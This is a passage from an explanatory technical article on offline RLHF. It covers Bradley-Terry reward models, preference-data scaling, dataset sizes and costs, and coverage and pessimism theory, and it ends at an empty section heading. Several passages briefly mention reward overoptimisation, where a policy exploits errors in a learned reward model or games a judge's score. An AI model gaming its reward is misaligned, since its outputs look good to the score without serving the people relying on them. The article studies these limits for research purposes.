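# Offline RLHF as a baseline for learning reward models: how much preference data it needs and where it fails

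## How a reward model is learned from comparisons, and what makes it offline

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system towards goals that people can recognise but struggle to write down as a rule. People compare two outputs and pick the better one. A neural network called the reward model learns to predict those picks, which teaches it to give any output a single score. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the AI system so that its outputs score higher. In offline RLHF, people make all their judgements at the start, on outputs the system produced before any of this training. This is the simplest version to run, and researchers use it as a baseline for newer ways of learning from preferences.

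The language model being trained is called the policy, a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses. A comparison, or preference label, is one person's judgement of which of two responses to the same prompt is better. A team might have a language model with 9 billion parameters and enough money for 20,000 comparisons. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained Gemma models of this size and gave their offline baseline up to 200,000 comparisons, ten times what the team could afford.

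### Why people compare instead of scoring

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked labellers for comparisons rather than scores, mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons. To remove the effect of human inconsistency, they also ran a test in which a program that knew the true reward supplied either exact scores or comparisons, and they fitted a reward model to each. Comparisons worked much better on simulated robots, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that they were hard to predict. On Atari games, neither kind of label was consistently better.

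Comparing two responses is also easier than writing one. In their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out that tone, politeness and creativity seldom have a single correct answer that a person could write out, but most people can say which of two attempts they prefer.

A drawback of comparisons is that they don't show how much better the winner is. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. Behaviour A is always worth 1 to a labeller. Behaviour B is worth 10 in 40% of cases, and in the other 60% the labeller overlooks its merit and counts it as 0. B is worth 4 on average, but A wins most of the comparisons.

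### From starting policy to labelled pairs

Offline training begins with a policy that can already answer questions. Developers pretrain a language model on a large body of text and then usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts at this step for InstructGPT, its instruction-following version of GPT-3 (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

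The starting policy then writes two responses to each prompt. The team samples with some randomness so that the responses differ, since a choice between identical responses provides no information about preferences. Asghari and colleagues drew each next token (a word or piece of a word) from the model's five most probable tokens. When they later tested their policies, they always took the most probable token.

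Next a labeller reads both responses and picks one. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) showed crowdworkers two replies at each turn of a chat and discarded the comparisons in which the worker reported only the weakest preference. Ouyang and colleagues asked for rankings of four to nine responses, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. Those pairs overlap heavily, and when the researchers shuffled them together as though they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. So 20,000 comparisons can contain quite different amounts of information. In the running case, the team will count one pair for each of 20,000 prompts.

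### The Bradley-Terry formula and the logistic loss

To build the reward model, the team copies the starting policy and replaces the last layer, which produces next-token probabilities. The new layer is small, starts with random weights, and outputs one number. Training has to turn that number into a useful score, which requires an assumption about how scores relate to choices.

Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Write r(x, A) for the score of response A to prompt x. The chance that a person picks A over B is then

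P(A over B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that shares its title with the survey, derives the second form from the first by dividing top and bottom by exp(r(x, A)). Only the gap between the scores appears in it. Adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary and developers choose one. In their work on summaries of Reddit posts, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, shifted the scores so that summaries written by people averaged zero.

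Chess ratings work the same way, since the difference between two players' Elo ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Bai and colleagues equate a one-point difference in reward-model score with a difference of about 174 Elo points.

For each comparison in the data, the loss is

loss = −ln σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)),

and training lowers its average over all the comparisons. Suppose the reward model currently scores A one point above B. It then predicts that people choose A with probability σ(1), or 73%. If the labeller does choose A, the loss is −ln 0.731, about 0.31. If the labeller chooses B, the loss is −ln 0.269, about 1.31. (A reward model with no opinion, scoring both the same, would incur 0.69 either way.)

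The size of the correction also depends on which response wins. At a gap of 1, the slope of the loss is 0.27 when A wins and 0.73 when B wins, so a surprising label changes the gap almost three times as much as an expected one. If people choose A 73% of the time, the many small increases and the few large decreases cancel exactly, and the gap stays at 1. In a good fit, a score gap therefore equals the log-odds of the choice, which is the logarithm of the probability of choosing A divided by the probability of choosing B. A gap of 2 corresponds to an 88% probability of choosing A, and a gap of 3 to 95%.

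Lambert notes that most developers make only one pass through the comparisons, to avoid overfitting.

### Training the policy, with a leash

The comparisons have now done their work. The policy writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The usual choice is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which limits how far any one update can move the policy. Nothing in the score itself stops the policy from drifting towards odd text that the reward model happens to rate highly, so Stiennon and colleagues trained on a reward with a penalty:

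R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)].

Here π(y | x) is the probability of response y under the trained policy, π₀(y | x) is its probability under the starting policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the trained policy is 20 times as likely as the starting policy to write a certain response, the logarithm of the ratio is about 3, and with β at 0.1 the response loses 0.3 points. The average of that logarithm over the trained policy's own responses is the KL divergence, the standard measure of how far the policy has moved. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and a limit on it is called a KL budget. Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to make the policy less likely to collapse onto a single kind of answer and to keep its responses close to those the reward model was trained on.

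The details of this step vary between baselines and matter when judging one. Asghari and colleagues replaced the raw score with the predicted probability of beating another sampled response, minus one half. Their penalty pulls the policy towards a running average of its own recent parameters, instead of the fixed starting model as is standard. They also saved the offline policy at regular intervals and kept the version with the highest win rate on 1,000 test prompts. Win rate is the average probability that a policy's response is preferred to that of a reference policy, here the starting model. A team using real labellers would have to pay for that selection on top of its 20,000 comparisons.

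Best-of-N sampling uses a reward model without spending compute on policy training. The starting policy generates N responses, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring one is used. Like policy training, this moves the output away from the starting policy. The KL divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.8 for 16 responses and 5.9 for 1,000. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used this formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* to plot best-of-N sampling and policy training on the same axis.

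Gao and colleagues also needed to know whether responses were improving, but asking people at every setting would have been too expensive. Instead, they used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold reward model, in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs, and the researchers held back a tenth of them for testing. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the remaining labels and then optimised against the proxies. Because the gold model can score any response, they could see where overoptimisation began, which is when the proxy score keeps rising but the gold model's score falls.

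Asghari and colleagues used the same design, with a gold model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. In Gao's experiment the higher-scoring response always won, while Asghari and colleagues drew the winner at random with the Bradley-Terry probability. Their simulated labels therefore follow the Bradley-Terry formula by construction. Human labels may not follow it, so the reward model is probably easier to fit in their experiment than it would be with human labels.

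### Offline, periodic and online

Asghari and colleagues distinguish three versions of RLHF by which policy wrote the compared responses and when. The running case shows what each version would involve.

In offline RLHF, the starting policy writes all 40,000 responses before the reward model exists. In periodic RLHF, the team divides its budget into rounds. After each round, it fits a new reward model to all the labels so far and trains a new policy, which writes the responses for the next round. In online RLHF, the current policy writes a small batch, people label it, and both the reward model and the policy change a little before the next batch. Asghari and colleagues used batches of 64 prompts, a size that would give the team roughly 312 updates. Their periodic version waited 400 batches, or 25,600 comparisons, between rounds. With rounds that long, the team would spend its budget before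 the first one ended, so its periodic run would in effect be offline.

Older papers use "offline" and "online" differently, which can mislead readers comparing results. Stiennon and colleagues described their setting as offline, but they alternated between collecting large batches of labels and retraining, which is periodic collection. Bai and colleagues retrained roughly every week and called this "iterated online" training, while noting that their use of "online" was unconventional. Even their "static" dataset is only partly offline, because about 54,000 of its 140,000 comparisons involve responses that an earlier reward model had selected by best-of-N, usually from 16 candidates. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) distinguishes the two settings by whether the algorithm can obtain new preferences during training. It favours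 large batches because updating a language model is expensive.

Offline collection reduces coverage, meaning how well the compared responses represent those that the trained policy will produce. The reward model learns from the starting policy's responses but then has to score responses from a policy that training has changed. Online collection keeps the compared responses close to the ones being scored, and Asghari and colleagues found that it produces more improvement per comparison.

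### How the method reached language models

RLHF with deep networks began online. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and kept collecting labels while the policy trained. They taught a one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, in under an hour. They tried offline collection only as an ablation, a test that removes one component to see what it contributes, and it did badly. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies.

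Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to text summaries, using 64,832 comparisons. People preferred the output of their 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the human-written reference 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times as large that had learned only from examples. Ouyang and colleagues extended the method to general instructions. Their labellers preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons came from the supervised starting policies and some from policies already trained with PPO, so the best-known example of the pipeline is mostly offline.

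Developers have since come to rely somewhat less on learned reward models. When a program can check a maths answer or run tests on code, they can use the result as the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons, recommends making tasks checkable wherever possible, because a policy can exploit errors in a learned score, but it acknowledges that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way. Rubrics are another option. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how a language model grades a response against explicit criteria and combines the results into one number.

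Learned reward models remain useful for chat. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) replaced half of the prompts in a maths training run with chat prompts and scored everything with one learned reward model. This kept the gains in maths and added most of the gains on open-ended tasks. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues at Amazon (2026) made RLHF the last of eight training stages because they thought its preference reward, which came from a judge on an open-ended objective, was the one the policy was most likely to game. That stage raised the model's win rate on the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard v2 benchmark from 38.6% to 53.0%, compared with 60.3% for the vendor's own version of the same base model.

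### Problems that better practice can fix, and problems it cannot

Casper and colleagues sorted the known problems with RLHF by whether they arise in the human feedback, the reward model or the policy. They call a problem tractable if improved methods within RLHF could reasonably address it, and fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF. Mistakes by hurried or bored labellers are tractable. Fundamental problems include tasks too hard for people to judge and the attempt to fit a whole society's differing wishes into one score. More labels may ease a fundamental problem without removing it, so developers have to avoid RLHF in those cases or add other safeguards. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between the two categories isn't sharp.

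Training pushes the policy towards unfamiliar responses, on which the reward model is inaccurate. Casper and colleagues class this problem as tractable, and the usual remedy is to collect new labels partway through training. A team that has committed all 20,000 comparisons in advance cannot do this, so the problem is less tractable offline. The team can only choose its pairs carefully beforehand and stop training before the policy moves too far from the responses in those pairs.

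## How many comparisons to collect

Projects that published their numbers have trained reward models on between about 16,000 and 26 million comparisons. The team's 20,000 would be near the bottom of that range, close to *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), an early OpenAI project that trained GPT-3 to answer questions with the help of a web browser. OpenAI collected about 21,500 comparisons, used roughly 16,000 to train the reward model and kept the rest for evaluation. At the top of the range, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gathered 40 million pairs from public datasets and trained on the 26 million that passed its checks.

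The table also includes the figure for Meta's Llama 2 from *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) and Liu and colleagues' figure for InternLM2-Reward, a family of open reward models.

| Project | Year | Amount | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Reddit summaries | 2020 | 64,832 | pairs |
| WebGPT | 2021 | 21,500 (16,000 for training) | pairs, with ties allowed |
| InstructGPT | 2022 | 33,000 | prompts, each with a ranking of several responses |
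| Anthropic's assistant | 2022 | 140,000 | pairs |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | 2.9 million | pairs |
| InternLM2-Reward | 2024 | 2.4 million | pairs |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 2025 | 26 million | pairs, mostly with machine-checked labels |

The counts in the rows measure different things. InstructGPT's 33,000 rankings yield between 200,000 and 1.2 million overlapping pairs. Skywork-Reward-V2 used by far the most pairs, yet people fully verified fewer than 500,000 of them.

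### What another doubling adds

Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on 8,000 to 64,000 of their summary comparisons. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy on unseen comparisons by about 1.1%, while doubling the size of the reward model raised it by about 1.8%.

The gain from doubling the number of comparisons depends on the dataset. Shen and colleagues ran the same kind of test on four public datasets, with reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety comparisons, had the highest average gain, at 2.4% to 4.7% per doubling. On all four datasets, the 7-billion-parameter models gained less from a doubling than the smaller ones. This is discouraging for a team whose reward model will have 9 billion parameters.

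These figures measure how well a reward model predicts choices. The team cares more about the quality of the policy's responses after optimisation against that reward model, and a small gain in accuracy could affect that quality a lot or hardly at all.

### Choosing the best of many draws

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied the true reward directly. They concluded that the most a policy can gain over its starting point grows roughly as

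√(min{log M, K}),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. The smaller of log M and K sets the limit. If comparisons are scarce, letting the policy move further doesn't help, and if the KL budget is tight, buying more comparisons doesn't help either.

If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 random draws is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above. Each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. For large n, the best of n draws is on average about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean, where log is the natural logarithm.

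In the theoretical model, the true rewards of all possible responses are independent draws from one normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response has probability p of being a suitable answer to a given prompt. The starting policy takes no account of reward, so its responses are average. The trained policy can use the results of M comparisons. Its gain is then at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

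The limit on data comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The labels carry no information about any other response, so its expected reward stays average. The policy can therefore do no better than choose the best compared response that suits the prompt. On average, at most 2pM compared responses suit the prompt, and the best of 2pM normal draws gives the formula. The same limit would apply if labellers gave exact scores instead of choices, because the argument depends only on which responses they looked at.

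The limit on K comes from an inequality in information theory. For any positive number t, a policy within K of the starting policy can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can get close to these limits. Their method takes about √(2M) responses and compares every possible pair. With 20,000 comparisons, that means 200 responses and 19,900 pairs, enough to rank all 200. The policy then draws as many suitable responses as the KL budget permits and picks the one that ranks highest. When labels are noisy, the method ranks responses by the share of comparisons each one wins, and the resulting errors shrink as the number of responses grows. The method's result has √M inside the logarithm where the upper limit has M. Since log √M is half of log M, the two results differ by a factor of at most about 1.4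 when K and M are large.

The theory also suggests that the KL budget should increase by the same amount as log(pM), so ten times as many comparisons would justify about 2.3 more units of KL divergence.

### A test with 300,000 simulated labels

The experiment follows the gold-model design that Gao and colleagues introduced. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from the chatbot-comparison site LMArena, and the researchers split these into 300 pairs per prompt. A public 70-billion-parameter reward model from the Llama-3.3-Nemotron family labelled the pairs. The researchers then trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these pairs.

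For the test, the same Qwen3 model wrote 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The researchers applied best-of-N sampling with each proxy and recorded its highest average gold score across many values of N. They also tried weighting responses with high proxy scores more heavily, which approximates the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

They then fitted four curves to the results from ten versions of the proxy, each trained on a different amount of data. For the smallest proxy with exact labels and best-of-N sampling, a curve in √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M, and 57.1% for a straight line in M. With exact labels, √(log M) also fitted best for the two larger proxies, at 98.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and about 97% for the largest.

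Exact labels are unrealistic, so the researchers repeated the runs for the two smaller proxies with winners drawn at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities. This flipped 33.6% of the labels. The √(log M) curve still explained 94.7% to 96.3% of the variation. For the smallest proxy, log M now fitted slightly better than √(log M) under both optimisation methods, but the difference was well within chance.

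So the experiment gives strong evidence that returns fall steeply and weaker evidence for the exact formula. It also provides more support than the proof does, because the theory, read literally, predicts no gain in this test. In the theoretical model, responses that never appeared in a comparison have average expected reward, and every response in the test was new to the proxy. Real reward models learn features that carry over from one response to another, which p represents only roughly.

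Several other features of the experiment limit what the team can learn from it. The researchers used no human labels and trained no policy with reinforcement learning. They found the best stopping point from the gold scores, which the team won't have. They also increased M by adding prompts while keeping 300 pairs for each, so their smallest dataset covered only two prompts. At the 20,000 comparisons the team plans to use, they would have had about 67 prompts.

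### What ten times the budget would buy

The formula gives a rough idea of what the team would gain by matching the 200,000 comparisons in Google DeepMind's offline baseline. The square root of the natural logarithm is 3.15 for 20,000 comparisons and 3.49 for 200,000, an increase of 11%. Another 11% increase would take a total of about 3.4 million comparisons. Over the whole range of the experiment, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the square root rises by about 40%.

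These percentages apply to √(log M), not to the reward itself, because each fitted curve also has a constant term. It is safer to calculate the share of the total improvement that arrives by a given point, since the constant cancels out. On the √(log M) curve, 20,000 comparisons give 60% of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and 200,000 give 94%. On the log M curve, 20,000 comparisons give 56%, so the choice between the two formulas hardly matters at this scale. If reward grew linearly with M, 20,000 comparisons would give only 6%.

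The summary experiments fit this pattern, since a constant gain in accuracy per doubling means that accuracy grows linearly with log M. At 1.1% per doubling, going from 20,000 comparisons to 200,000 would add a little under 4% to accuracy, if the trend held that far.

### More prompts or more responses per prompt

A set of 20,000 comparisons could contain one pair on each of 20,000 prompts or ten pairs on each of 2,000. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) tested a similar choice on 11,000 maths questions in *Does RLHF Scale?*. In one series, they used every question and varied the number of sample solutions per question from 5 to 40. In the other, they kept 40 solutions per question and varied the number of questions, starting from an eighth of the set. Both series include a dataset of 55,000 solutions, which covers all 11,000 questions in the first series and 1,375 in the second.

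Among reward models trained on datasets of equal size, those trained on more questions were better at picking correct solutions from a batch of 4 or 64, and the advantage was larger with 64. Performance rose almost linearly with the number of questions, with no sign of the steeply diminishing returns that Aouad and colleagues found.

The two results are hard to compare. The maths labels marked each solution as right or wrong, which avoids the noise and ambiguity of human preferences. The largest maths dataset also had 11 times as many prompts as the largest one in the gold-model experiment. Still, Hou and colleagues provide the better evidence on how to divide a fixed budget, because they varied prompts and responses separately. Their result favours the team's plan of one pair per prompt, although neither experiment tested so few pairs per prompt.

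Returns fell quickly in policy training, which uses prompts but no new labels. Hou and colleagues collected more than 200,000 prompts for this step, but scores on maths and coding tests rose early and then levelled off, even as the reward kept climbing. Sampling four responses per prompt instead of one helped considerably, but going from 8 to 16 added little. These limits concern computing time, so they don't directly show how many comparisons to buy. But they mean that a team with too few labels can't make up the difference by training its policy for longer.

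A bigger reward model isn't a dependable substitute either. A reward model with 32 billion parameters led to better policies than one with 9 billion on reasoning tasks, but the smaller one led to better results on AlignBench, a test of general chat quality in Chinese. Hou and colleagues suspect that the larger model overfitted to noise in the preference labels.

### Why uncurated pairs add so little

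The calculations so far have treated all comparisons as equally useful. Shen and colleagues found large differences between datasets when they tested reward models on RewardBench, a standard benchmark that tests whether a reward model can identify the better of two responses. For most datasets and tasks, using more than about 10,000 examples didn't improve results, and sometimes made them worse. In one comparison, a reward model trained on 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF did better than one trained on 140,000 from Anthropic's dataset.

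Liu and colleagues tested the idea at a much larger scale by training a separate reward model on each of the popular public datasets and another on all of them together. The model trained on the combined data averaged 68.9 across seven benchmarks, slightly below the 69.4 of the model trained on the best single dataset. The model trained only on HelpSteer3, an NVIDIA dataset, scored 68.2. In his textbook chapter *Preference Data*, Lambert counts HelpSteer3 among the largest recent sets of human preferences released for models. In another test, adding 12 million unchecked pairs to a small starting set did not improve on a reward model trained on the starting set alone.

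To fix this, they checked the labels in two stages. They started with 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources, and over 99% of the pairs contained text from a language model. In the first stage, language models wrote notes on each pair, covering the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, and what a good answer should contain. Human annotators used the notes to verify a portion of the labels. The annotators had to look up factual claims with a search engine and have a language model run any code. They could consult chatbots but had to make the final decision themselves, and they threw out pairs they couldn't decide.

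The researchers then trained a reward model on labels from language models and tested it against the human-verified labels. For each pair that the reward model got wrong or was unsure about, they searched the collection for up to eight similar pairs. Language models labelled these, with human-verified examples in the prompt. After eight rounds, the researchers had roughly a million pairs.

The second stage covered the remaining tens of millions of pairs and involved no people. The researchers trained another reward model on the human-verified labels alone. They kept a pair if its original label agreed with this model and with either the best reward model from the first stage or a panel of language models. About 26 million pairs passed. The researchers also tried reversing labels among the 14 million rejected pairs, and adding those pairs raised their best reward model's average score from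 85.8 to 88.6. People who checked a sample agreed with 86% of the labels that the filter had kept and 92% of those it had reversed.

Human effort mattered more than its small share of the data would suggest. In a test of a single round, filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3. Labels added 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and two responses, and 3.2 points when they also had the notes, search engines and chatbots. Most preference projects, including the team's, collect labels without these aids.

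Better data also produced better policies. Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with reinforcement learning against two reward models of similar size, an older one from the same group and a new one. Llama's average score on four chat benchmarks fell from 33.2 to 31.6 with the older reward model and rose to 40.9 with the new one. Both reward models improved Qwen2.5-7B, whose score rose from 40.0 to 45.9 with the older one and to 52.3 with the new one.

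These gains may be larger than a chat project should expect. The researchers estimate that about three quarters of their pairs have an objectively better answer, and many of the benchmarks use software-generated labels. They also cite *WorldPM* (2025), a large-scale study of preference modelling in which more data improved performance on objective preferences but not on subjective ones.

### What 20,000 comparisons can buy

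WebGPT is the closest precedent. Nakano and colleagues trained its reward model on about 16,000 comparisons. In 68% of cases, people preferred the answer it scored highest out of 64 to an answer from a policy trained only to imitate human examples. Reinforcement learning against the same reward model achieved 58%, and combining the two methods brought no significant further gain. People also preferred the best-of-64 answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time.

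The team's result will probably differ somewhat, because WebGPT had 175 billion parameters and 98% of its comparisons concerned questions from a single Reddit forum. Labels for general chat have to cover a much wider range of requests. Smaller policies may benefit more, though. Using a 32-billion-parameter reward model, Hou and colleagues improved a 9-billion-parameter policy by an average of 4.4% on reasoning tests, but a 200-billion-parameter policy by only 1.9%.

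Prices vary widely. Liu and colleagues put the cost of a human-verified pair at $0.10 to $0.70, so 20,000 pairs would cost $2,000 to $14,000. Their team of fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, and would have needed seven to ten weeks to label that many. Some of the annotators were researchers who received no extra pay for the work. Lambert puts the price of a smaller contract with a commercial data vendor at about $500,000, with the data typically delivered over six weeks, and warns that teams often have to discard much of the early data.

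Because returns fall so steeply, the team can set some comparisons aside with little loss. Holding back 2,000 for testing lowers √(log M) by only about 0.5%, and cutting the order in half, to 10,000, lowers it by less than 4%. If the money saved would pay for labellers to check facts and run code before choosing, the smaller order is probably the better purchase. The team could also spend part of the savings on labels from language models guided by human examples. Liu and colleagues price these at about $0.05 each in their sample budget, against $0.50 for a human label. At those prices, 10,000 human labels cost as much as 100,000 machine labels, though with machine labels the baseline would no longer rely purely on human feedback.

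## Which pairs to compare

The choice of which responses to compare can matter more than the number of comparisons. A thousand comparisons of the same two responses measure the gap between them precisely but provide no information about a third. If training later moves the policy towards responses like the third, the reward model's scores for them will be little better than guesses.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, made this precise for a simplified reward model. They assumed that the true score is a weighted sum of d features,

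r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y),

where φ(x, y) is the list of d numbers that a language model computes just before its last layer, and θ is the list of weights that the fit has to find. The features stay fixed, and labels follow the Bradley-Terry model.

For each comparison, take the difference between the two responses' feature vectors and call it z. Let Σ be the average of zzᵀ over all n comparisons. If θ̂ is the fitted list of weights, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

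√[(θ̂ − θ)ᵀ Σ (θ̂ − θ)] ≤ C √[(d + log(1/δ)) / n].

The left side is the typical (root-mean-square) error in the fitted score gaps over the pairs people compared. It shrinks roughly as √(d/n). With 4,000 features, √(d/n) is 0.45 for 20,000 comparisons and 0.14 for 200,000. These numbers only show the trend, because C grows exponentially with the range of possible scores.

The bound covers only the kinds of difference that appear in the data. If a feature never differs within a compared pair, it contributes nothing to Σ, and its fitted weight could be badly wrong without affecting the left side of the bound.

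### How one lucky win can mislead the policy

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. A is good, with a true score of 1, B is ordinary, at 0, and C is poor, at −1. The team compares A with B 999 times and C with B once.

A wins about 73% of its comparisons, so its fitted score is close to 1. C has a 27% chance of winning its only comparison. If it does, the data contain one win for C and no losses, and the logistic loss keeps falling as C's score rises. The fit therefore raises C's score as far as the limits allow, well above A's. A policy that always picks the highest score will then choose C, which is 2 points worse than A. Averaged over both outcomes of C's single comparison, the policy does about 0.54 points worse than choosing A, and more comparisons of A with B won't reduce that gap.

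Zhu and colleagues proved a general version of this result. In their four-response example, the policy that is greedy on the plain fit scores at least 0.1 below the best possible score on average, for every n above 1. One step of the proof assumes more than 500 comparisons, but they saw the same failure in simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, each repeated 100 times. The fitted weights converged in the sense of the bound above, but the policy remained poor.

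### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

The remedy is to judge each response by the lowest score the data plausibly allow. If C wins its only comparison, its true win rate could still be as low as 5% at the 5% significance level, which corresponds to a score of −2.9. A's 999 comparisons put its lowest plausible score at about 0.9. B's score is fixed at 0, so the policy now chooses A even when C wins its comparison by luck.

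This approach is called pessimism. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the theory, contrasts it with the optimism that is standard in online learning. An online learner that overrates an unfamiliar option can try it and collect the data to correct the mistake, which an offline learner cannot do. The drawback of pessimism is that the policy also avoids unfamiliar responses that are excellent.

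For linear scores, Zhu and colleagues consider every θ that is compatible with the data, find the worst value each policy could have, and choose the policy whose worst value is highest. This amounts to subtracting a penalty proportional to

κ = √(uᵀ Σ⁻¹ u),

where u is the average feature vector of the policy's responses minus a reference vector. They suggest the most common feature vector in the data as the reference, which in the example is B's. Then κ is 1.0 for a policy that always chooses A and 31.6 for one that always chooses C.

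κ is also a formal measure of coverage, with lower values meaning better coverage. The pessimistic policy falls short of the best policy by at most a constant times √[(d + log(1/δ)) / n] × κ, where κ is the value for the best policy. Zhu and colleagues proved that no method can improve on this in the worst case by more than a constant factor.

The data therefore have to cover one good policy, not every policy that training might produce. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) says that recent theory has gradually moved from requiring coverage of all policies to requiring coverage of just one. If the data cover the best policy poorly, the same guarantee holds relative to any other policy, using that policy's κ.

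This is harder to apply to a 9-billion-parameter reward model because its features change during training, and because Zhu and colleagues' error bound for nonlinear scores contains a term that doesn't shrink as n grows. They point to the KL penalty as a practical substitute, since it keeps the policy near responses that the data cover. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) extends the theory of pessimism to policies trained with that penalty.

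However, the KL penalty is a crude substitute because it depends on how often the starting policy produces a response, not on how well the comparisons have tested it. If the starting policy produced A and C equally often, the penalty would treat them the same, and C's lucky win would still decide the outcome.

### Coverage in language models

*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* uses a coverage coefficient that doesn't require linear scores. It is the largest possible value of

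(average error on the target policy's responses)² / (average squared error on the collected pairs),

over all the preference functions that the model could represent and all the policies that the target might face. The error here is the difference between a candidate preference function and the fitted one. The pessimistic policy's shortfall is at most proportional to the square root of the coefficient divided by n. If the coefficient is 100 times as large, the same guarantee takes 100 times as many comparisons.

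The researchers argue that this coefficient probably becomes extremely large for language models, and they give two pieces of evidence. One is an average density ratio π/π₀, which the KL penalty also uses, that they take from a figure in Bai and colleagues' work. The average is above exp(25), or about 72 billion. At that ratio, a response that the trained policy writes one time in ten would appear about once in 720 billion draws from the starting policy, and the team will collect only 40,000 responses.

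They also considered using responses from Gemma-7B-it to train Gemma-2B-it. On 15,000 prompts, the average KL divergence between the two models was 456.4. Responses from another model, even one in the same family, can therefore be very different from what the policy being trained would generate.

This evidence shows that a theoretical guarantee is out of reach, not that offline training fails. A density ratio treats every response as unrelated to every other, so a response with one word changed counts as a new response with no data. Reward models can apply what they learn from one response to another, for example about what makes an explanation clear. In Zhu and colleagues' four-response problem, the best response never appears in a comparison, yet κ for it is close to 1 because the compared pairs test the feature that makes it best. The researchers also didn't compute the coefficient for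 a real reward model. In their experiment, a preference model judged a policy trained on offline labels to be better than its starting policy 88% of the time.

### When the error falls exponentially

The √(d/n) rate describes the worst case. *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons* (Chen and Tan, 2024) shows that for a fixed problem, the expected loss can fall as exp(−n/H), up to constants in the exponent. H measures how hard the problem is and depends on how far each response falls short of the best one. The paper also proves that no algorithm can achieve a faster rate in general.

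Choosing the better of two responses only requires getting their order right, not measuring the gap between them. Suppose response A beats response B in 73% of comparisons and the team goes by majority vote. The majority is wrong about 5% of the time after 11 comparisons, 0.3% after 31 and 0.02% after 51. The estimate of the gap improves much more slowly, since its error only halves when the number of comparisons quadruples. When the gap is a tenth as large, a majority vote needs roughly 100 times as many comparisons to be equally reliable.

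This result is consistent with the failure that Zhu and colleagues proved, because the two papers let the data grow in different ways. Zhu and colleagues kept one pair at a single comparison however large n became. Chen and Tan fixed each pair's share of the data, so the number of comparisons for every compared pair rises with n and random variation averages out.

The result also requires a finite set of prompts and responses, scores that are linear in known features, and a single best response to each prompt. For any two responses to the same prompt, the difference between their feature vectors must also be a weighted sum of the feature differences between pairs that people have compared. Otherwise, two problems with different best responses could produce identical data, and no algorithm could do well on both.

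A language model can give an enormous number of responses, many of them almost equally good, so H would be huge. The exponential rate is more relevant to narrow choices, such as which of five fixed refusal messages people prefer. For open-ended chat, the slower rate is more likely.

### Margin and connectivity

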